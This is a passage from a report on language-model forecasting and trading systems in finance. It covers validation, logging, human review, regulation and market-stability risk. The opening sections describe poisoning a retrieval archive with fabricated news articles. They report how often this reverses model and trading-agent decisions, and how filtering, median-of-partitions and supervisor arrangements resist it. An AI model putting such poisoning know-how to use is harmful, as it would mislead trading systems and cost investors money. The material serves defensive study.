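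Asking the model whether a passage is fabricated is a poor test on its own. Four models flagged 98% of the false articles but also 46% of the genuine passages. If 10 of 1,000 passages were false, they would flag about 10 false ones and 455 genuine ones, so about 2% of the flagged passages would be false. The models cannot confirm recent events from their training data, which lacks true recent news as well as false news.

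A filter that removes all flagged passages still cut the reversal rate from 74% to 23%, close to ordinary variation. However, it also discarded 34% of the genuine passages. When no false article was present, it changed 27% of decisions, compared with 18% for a plain re-run. It removed only 35% of the false reports that more closely resembled real news.

The other defence divides the archive into eight parts, makes one forecast from each and reports the median. Suppose the eight forecasts are +0.2%, +0.4%, +0.5%, +0.6%, +0.8%, +0.9%, +1.1% and +1.2%. If a false article changes the last forecast to −5%, the average falls from +0.71% to −0.06%, but the median falls only from +0.70% to +0.55%. In the test, the reversal rate was 82% when all eight forecasts used the false article and 14% when the article was kept in one part.

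Using both defences kept the reversal rate at 7% to 11% with four false articles, about the level of ordinary variation for a median of eight forecasts. The rate reached 18% with sixteen false articles. The combination needs 48 model calls per forecast, and it changed 29% of decisions when there were no false articles. It also requires enough control of the archive to divide it up, which a bank has over its own store of licensed news but a system that searches the open web does not.

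### What false news costs a trading agent

Wang and Saxena measured how false information affects trading results, using an agent built on GPT-4o mini, an older and cheaper model. False information changed 62% of the agent's decisions across 15 US shares. They then simulated its trading over two months of past prices, with $10,000 in cash and $10,000 in borrowed money. A single false item made little difference to the final balance. The table compares the agent's results when it read repeated false news with its results when it read only real news.

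| Share | Final balance, false good news | Largest fall from a peak, false good news | Final balance, false bad news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | −$698 | 15.4 points deeper | +$45 |
| Microsoft | +$503 | 16.7 points deeper | $0 |
| Alphabet | +$668 | 6.5 points deeper | −$783 |
| Meta | +$823 | 3.4 points deeper | +$353 |
| Micron | +$4,904 | 4.6 points deeper | −$799 |
| Devon Energy | +$1,654 | 0.7 points deeper | −$670 |
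| Average | +$1,309 | 7.9 points deeper | −$309 |

The agent lost an average of 3% of its money when given false bad news, mainly because it sold or avoided shares that then rose. False good news made money because shares were rising, and Micron alone accounts for more than half of the total gain. In a falling market, false bad news would probably have made money and false good news lost it. The deeper falls in the portfolio's value are a better measure of the harm, because the agent was taking risks that its strategy had not called for.

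Larger models gave only partial protection against false information. The five strongest attacks changed 65% of decisions with GPT-4o mini, 44% with GPT-4o and 45% with GPT-5.

The arrangement of agents mattered more. In a test on eight stocks, false information changed 75% of a single agent's decisions. When three analyst agents debated before a trader agent acted, the rate was 74%, because the analysts seemed to converge on the false story. When the three instead reported separately to another agent that combined their findings for the trader, the rate was 9%.

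This seems to conflict with the results for the AIA Forecaster, which also has a supervisor. The supervisor's authority may explain the difference. The AIA Forecaster's supervisor noted weak sourcing in 29% of the runs with a false article, but it could replace the agents' average only when it was highly confident, and it did so in 10 of 300 runs. In Wang and Saxena's arrangement, the trader always acted on the combined assessment. A pipeline this cautious might also react late to true news, so a firm should test it on both true and false news.

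Wang and Saxena also propose limits outside the model, such as a cap on any trade that relies on an unconfirmed report, but they did not test the cap. Their agent typically committed about $16,000 per decision after false good news, so a 10% fall in the share price would mean a loss of $1,600. A $2,000 cap would reduce that loss to $200.

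## Who checks these systems, and what do regulators require?

A firm that uses a forecasting system has to do most of the checking itself. Regulators hold the firm responsible for the results, but few of their rules cover how to test a language model. The main US guidance on testing banks' models has excluded generative AI, the kind that writes text, since April 2026. Firms still have older duties, including supervising staff and describing products honestly to clients.

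### Testing before use

Validation means testing whether a system works well enough for its intended use. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is about ordinary statistical models, but much of its advice also suits language models. It recommends "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent of the developers and have enough influence to get changes made. Banks generally validate a model before its first use. If they urgently need a model before it can be validated, they can restrict its use or monitor it more closely.

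The guidance separates design review from outcomes analysis, which compares the model's output with what happened. In a retrieval system, a design review might find that the program ranks passages before removing those from after the forecast date, a mistake that would be hard to notice in the answers.

Outcomes analysis is quick for some tasks and very slow for others. If a validator asks a system 300 questions about company filings and it answers 90% correctly, the margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points. A few people could check all the answers in a week.

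Forecasts of share prices take much longer to check. If a system predicts the direction correctly 52% of the time, the validator needs thousands of independent forecasts for an 80% chance of telling it apart from a coin toss:

forecasts needed = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / (0.52 − 0.50)² = 4,900

Here 1.96 is the usual threshold for significance, 0.84 corresponds to the 80% chance, and 0.25 is the variance of a coin toss. At ten independent forecasts a day, the test takes 490 trading days, or almost two years. The supplier will probably have replaced the model by then. A bank can therefore show that a system finds figures reliably long before it can show that it forecasts returns.

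### Records and monitoring

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees US brokerage firms. Its *GenAI* advice page suggests that firms store logs of prompts and outputs and track which model version they used and when.

A retrieval system's log has to include the passages it retrieved as well as the trader's question. If the system predicts that a company will beat its earnings estimate and the company misses, an engineer can use the logged passages to tell whether the search failed to retrieve a profit warning or the language model failed to use it. Running the search again would not settle this, because publishers may have changed their pages since. The log should also record when each passage was published and when the search was run.

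Storing the retrieved text takes little space. If each forecast uses five passages of 500 words, or about 15 kilobytes, then 1,000 forecasts a day produce about 15 megabytes. Data licences are more likely to be an obstacle than storage, since a vendor may limit how long customers can keep its material.

The firm can also rerun saved questions and passages to detect changes in the system's behaviour. If it reruns 200 of them each week, and a plain rerun changes 18% of decisions, as in Zhang and Stadie's test, around 36 changes would be normal. This number would typically vary by about 5 by chance, so more than about 47 changes would suggest that the supplier had altered the model. The firm would then have to find out whether the new answers were better or worse.

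Average accuracy can hide serious failures, as the fabricated articles in the same study showed. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published a framework for its examiners in November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework suggests that banks monitor both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm.

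### Does human review catch mistakes?

The OCC's framework distinguishes between a human "in the loop", who approves each output before anyone uses it, and a human "on the loop", who watches the system and can step in. Which is practical often depends on the amount of work. Approving 200 orders a day at five minutes each takes nearly 17 hours, which is more than two full-time employees can manage.

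Review can also make results worse. Suppose a system gets 90 of 100 figures right, and a reviewer corrects five of the ten errors. If the reviewer also changes three correct figures to wrong ones, 92 end up right. If the reviewer does this to six correct figures, only 89 do.

Experiments show that people often rely too much on a model whose answers sound confident. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) designed a case that GPT-4 would tend to get wrong and gave it to business consultants, with spreadsheet data and interview notes. About 84% of the consultants working without AI reached the right answer, compared with 60% to 70% of those who used GPT-4. Brief training on how to use the model did not prevent the drop in accuracy.

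Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two did alone. Working together tended to improve results when people were better than the AI at the task, and to worsen them when the AI was better. People who know more than the AI are probably better at judging when to overrule it.

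Stock analysis is a more favourable example. In *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine* (2024), Sean Cao, Wei Jiang and colleagues trained an AI on company disclosures and economic data, and it predicted returns better than most human analysts. Adding the analysts' forecasts improved the predictions and substantially reduced extreme errors. The analysts had an advantage with companies in financial distress and those with many intangible assets, such as patents. But a statistical program combined the two sets of forecasts, so the study doesn't show that an analyst who reads and signs off an AI's forecast would do as well.

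For these systems, human sign-off is probably most useful for checking facts. A reviewer can open a filing and see that the system used the wrong year. No document shows whether a share will rise tomorrow, so a reviewer who overrules a return forecast may only be replacing one weak guess with another.

Sagalow (2026) reports in *Why AI has eclipsed cyberattacks as firms' top compliance problem* that 85% of surveyed firms called AI a top compliance priority, while 37% were concerned about cybersecurity. Yet few firms have adopted clear policies on human oversight, according to Shaw (2026) in *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks*.

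### What US banking regulators expect

From 2011, the main US guidance on banks' models was SR 11-7, a Federal Reserve letter. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, the revised guidance described above. The new guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The agencies dropped some of the more specific expectations, such as annual reviews and duties for boards, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*.

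SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and regulators will not criticise a bank simply for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to a breach of the law or unsafe banking practices.

A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks are supposed to choose suitable controls for them through their general risk management. A bank that forecasts takeovers with the more accurate language-model system of Jajal and colleagues therefore lacks the model-specific guidance it would have if it used a statistical method such as XGBoost. SR 26-2 also doesn't explain how to treat a combination of the two, such as a statistical model that uses a language model's sentiment scores.

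Regulators have signalled that the technology changes too fast for definitive guidance. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that banks still have to deal with the risks. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, criticises the agencies for leaving bankers to sort out many of the problems themselves. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell says the agencies plan to ask for information about how banks use AI, including generative AI.

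The OCC's framework of 4 November 2026 fills part of this gap. It covers banks' market activities as well as lending and customer service. Following an executive order, the OCC (2026) uses "Super Intelligence" for AI systems in general, whether or not they are more capable than people.

The framework's main principle is that controls should be stricter where a failure could have worse consequences. The OCC points out that a simple program with permission to start transactions can be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps draft internal documents. By the same reasoning, a news summariser and a trading agent need very different controls even if they run on the same language model. The framework doesn't create requirements for banks, but it gives them a good idea of what examiners may ask.

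State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. In September 2026, their umbrella group published its own questions, documents and risk levels that examiners may use when inspecting AI, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

US regulators issued separate guidance on banks' outside suppliers in 2023, and in September 2026 they proposed a less detailed replacement. Banks would remain liable for what suppliers do when carrying out regulated banking activities, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The public can comment until 16 December, and the agencies plan to withdraw the 2023 guidance only once the new text is final, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). Like SR 26-2, the new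 guidance would not be binding.

### Rules for brokers and advisers

FINRA's binding rules require brokerage firms to supervise their business and communicate fairly with customers, whether a person or a program does the work. FINRA reminded firms of their existing duties in its December 2025 report, which also discussed the risks of AI agents for the first time, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025).

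A quarter of member firms have told FINRA that they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier, according to Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*. FINRA's next annual report, published on 7 December 2026, went further than the previous one. It suggested giving agents narrow access to systems, keeping detailed logs of their actions and establishing clear authority to shut them down. It also suggested keeping agents out of systems for trading, payments and changing accounts. A firm that followed this advice could have an agent research a trade, but a person or a separate program would have to place the order.

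The Market Access Rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, requires brokers with access to an exchange to have automatic controls that block orders above preset limits and orders that appear to be mistakes. The rule applies regardless of what produced the order.

In August 2012, a faulty conventional trading program at Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders and lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The SEC fined the firm $12 million the following year for breaking the Market Access Rule. Order limits are among the easiest controls to apply to a language model, because they work even if nobody understands why the model made its decision.

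The SEC has no rule specifically about AI forecasts. In 2023 it proposed a rule on conflicts of interest when firms use predictive technology with clients, but it withdrew it in 2025. However, AI-related threats are among its examiners' priorities for fiscal 2027, according to *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus* (Almazora, 2026).

The table summarises the US position in December 2026.

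| Rule or guidance | Who it concerns | Does it cover generative AI? | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 on models | Banks, mainly those above $30 billion | No | No |
| OCC framework | Examiners of national banks | Yes | No |
| Guidance on suppliers | Banks | Yes, like any other outside product | No |
| FINRA's supervision rules | Brokerage firms | Yes, whatever tool the firm uses | Yes |
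| Market Access Rule | Brokers with access to an exchange | Yes, whatever produced the order | Yes |

### Misleading claims about AI

The best-known SEC cases about AI in investing concern false claims rather than bad forecasts. In March 2024, the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions agreed to pay a combined $400,000 without admitting or denying the charges, according to Reuters' *US SEC fines two investment advisers over AI claims* (2024). PLANADVISER's *2 Advisers Fined for ‘AI Washing’ Marketing Violations* reports that Delphia's share was $225,000. Delphia had told investors that its AI used clients' data to help choose investments, but the SEC found that it did not.

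Later that year, the SEC settled a case over alleged false statements about automated AI trading. It had charged an adviser, its parent company, the parent's chief executive and a board member (Seward & Kissel, 2024). The SEC often charges individuals, and at least one was included in two-thirds of the 235 standalone enforcement actions it filed in fiscal 2026 (SEC, 2026).

Some supposed AI systems don't exist. The SEC has sued two companies that allegedly took $12.5 million from more than 300 investors through a fake crypto trading platform, an average of up to about $42,000 per investor. Romero (2026) reports in *Fake signals, frozen accounts* that the promoters posed as advisers from well-known firms and sent invented AI trading signals to WhatsApp groups. Claims Journal's *Fake WhatsApp-Fueled Trades Bilked Investors, SEC Says* (2026) puts losses from fake AI stock-trading schemes at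 more than $15 million, though the two totals may overlap.

A real system can also have a misleading record. The SEC's marketing rule for advisers treats a backtest as hypothetical performance. An adviser may advertise it only to an audience for whom it is relevant, and must give that audience enough information to understand its assumptions and risks. A backtest covering a period before the model's training cutoff would be difficult to present fairly without explaining that the model may have been trained on data that included the outcomes.

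David Woodcock, the SEC's head of enforcement, said the agency is also examining what AI companies disclose to investors, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026).

### Rules in Europe and Singapore

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its strictest duties on a list of high-risk uses. In finance, the list includes assessing whether people are creditworthy and pricing life and health insurance, but not forecasting share prices or trading. A bank that used one language model both to forecast earnings and to decide on personal loans would face these duties only for the loans. The duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

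Older EU rules have more effect on trading. Investment firms whose algorithms place orders must test them, review them every year and be able to cancel all outstanding orders at once. In May 2024, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) issued a statement on AI in services for retail investors. ESMA holds a firm's management responsible for how the firm uses AI, and is also concerned about staff using public chatbots without approval.

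The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. It requires financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. When a contract covers an important function, it must give the firm rights to inspect and audit the supplier, and the firm must have a plan for leaving that supplier. European authorities can also directly oversee suppliers that they consider critical. Their first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including Bloomberg, LSEG's data business and the largest cloud providers. It did not include OpenAI or Anthropic, although a bank may reach their models through one of the cloud providers on the list.

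In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority has said it does not plan extra rules for AI. It relies on existing ones, some of which make named senior managers personally accountable. The Bank of England's principles for managing models took effect in May 2024 for banks that use approved internal models to calculate their capital requirements. The principles count systems with qualitative outputs as models, so they can cover a program that labels news "positive" or "negative". SR 26-2 defines models more narrowly, by their quantitative estimates.

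In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines that explicitly cover generative AI and AI agents. Under the guidelines, financial institutions would list their uses of AI and rate each one by its impact, complexity and how much the institution relies on it.

### When the supplier controls the model

A bank can rarely inspect a commercial language model's parameters or training data. SR 26-2 notes the same problem with ordinary models, whose suppliers may withhold code, data or methods. It recommends that banks learn what they can about the design and development data, validate the product and compare its output with real outcomes.

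Accuracy on past outcomes is weak evidence that a language model can forecast, because it may have memorized them, so the bank has to record forecasts before the results are known. Ten independent forecasts each trading day for six months gives about 1,260 forecasts. That is enough for an 80% chance of detecting that a system does better than chance (50%) if it is right 54% of the time, but not if it is right 52% of the time.

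The supplier may also change the model during those six months. Banks can reduce this problem by choosing a fixed, dated version where the supplier offers one, and by signing a contract that requires the supplier to give notice before withdrawing it. A bank that runs an open model on its own computers can keep that model unchanged indefinitely, but usually still can't inspect its training data.

Comparing two versions of a model is easier than proving that either can forecast. Suppose the old and new versions answer the same 500 questions from the same passages, and in 100 cases exactly one of them is right. If the new version is right in 60 of those cases and the old one in 40, the new version's accuracy is four percentage points higher. If the two versions were equally accurate, the new one would be right in 60 or more of those 100 cases only about 3% of the time, so this is reasonable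 evidence of an improvement. The bank should run this comparison before it switches, because an update that improves general reasoning may make the model worse at a narrow task.

The same applies to the other parts of the system. A data vendor may correct old figures or change how a tool labels financial years, and a new embedding model can retrieve different passages for the same question. Tests that reuse saved passages will miss these changes, so the firm should also rerun the search. If a firm tests only the complete system, it may blame the language model for an error that came from the data.

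### What happens if many firms use the same model?

A system can pass every test at each firm and still make the market less stable. Suppose ten funds each own $10 million of a company's shares, and each has a 10% chance of selling on a given day. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten sell on the same day is one in 10 billion. If they all follow the same model with the same data, they will together try to sell $100 million of shares on one day in ten. If there are too few buyers, the price could fall sharply and cause other funds to sell.

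In *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national authorities, identified similar trading and dependence on a few suppliers as possible threats. In 2025, the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) raised concerns about concentration among suppliers, and the Bank of England warned that widely used models could lead firms to take similar positions and act alike under stress.

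These warnings concern what could happen, and some experimental evidence suggests the opposite. Herding in the strict sense means copying other people instead of acting on one's own information. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), the Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee gave language models a trading experiment that earlier researchers had run with finance professionals. The models relied more on their private information and herded less than the professionals had.

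A simplified version shows why copying is usually a mistake in this experiment. A share is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100, and each trader receives a private hint that is right 70% of the time. The first trader gets a good hint, values the share at 70 and buys it for 50. The price then rises to 70 because the purchase reveals the hint. If the second trader gets a bad hint, the two hints cancel out and the share is worth 50 on average. The second trader should therefore sell at 70, and a trader who copies the first one instead pays 20 too much.

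Hansen and Lee could get the models to herd in versions of the experiment where following others was the profitable choice. The models also showed some human biases.

More importantly, the traders in this experiment receive different private hints. Ten funds that use the same news service and model in effect receive the same hint, so they can all sell at once without copying anyone. The experiment is good evidence that models imitate less than people do, but it doesn't test this case, which worries regulators most.

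Using different models may not solve the problem either. Trading tests by Zhu and colleagues and by Carlin and colleagues suggest that models from different developers can favour the same kinds of shares, such as volatile ones or those of companies in the news. Neither study shows that AI has moved a whole market.

Firms that depend on the same suppliers can also fail together. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the three most common suppliers of AI models accounted for 44% of the model suppliers UK firms named. An outage or faulty update at one of them, or a false story in a widely used news feed, could affect many firms within hours.

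SR 26-2 recommends that banks look for shared data, assumptions and methods among their own models. A bank could do this for language models too, for instance by checking how often its trading desks' systems recommend the same trade on the same day. But a bank can't see which models its competitors use or what those models are about to recommend. Only supervisors who collect this information from many firms could measure the risk for the whole market.
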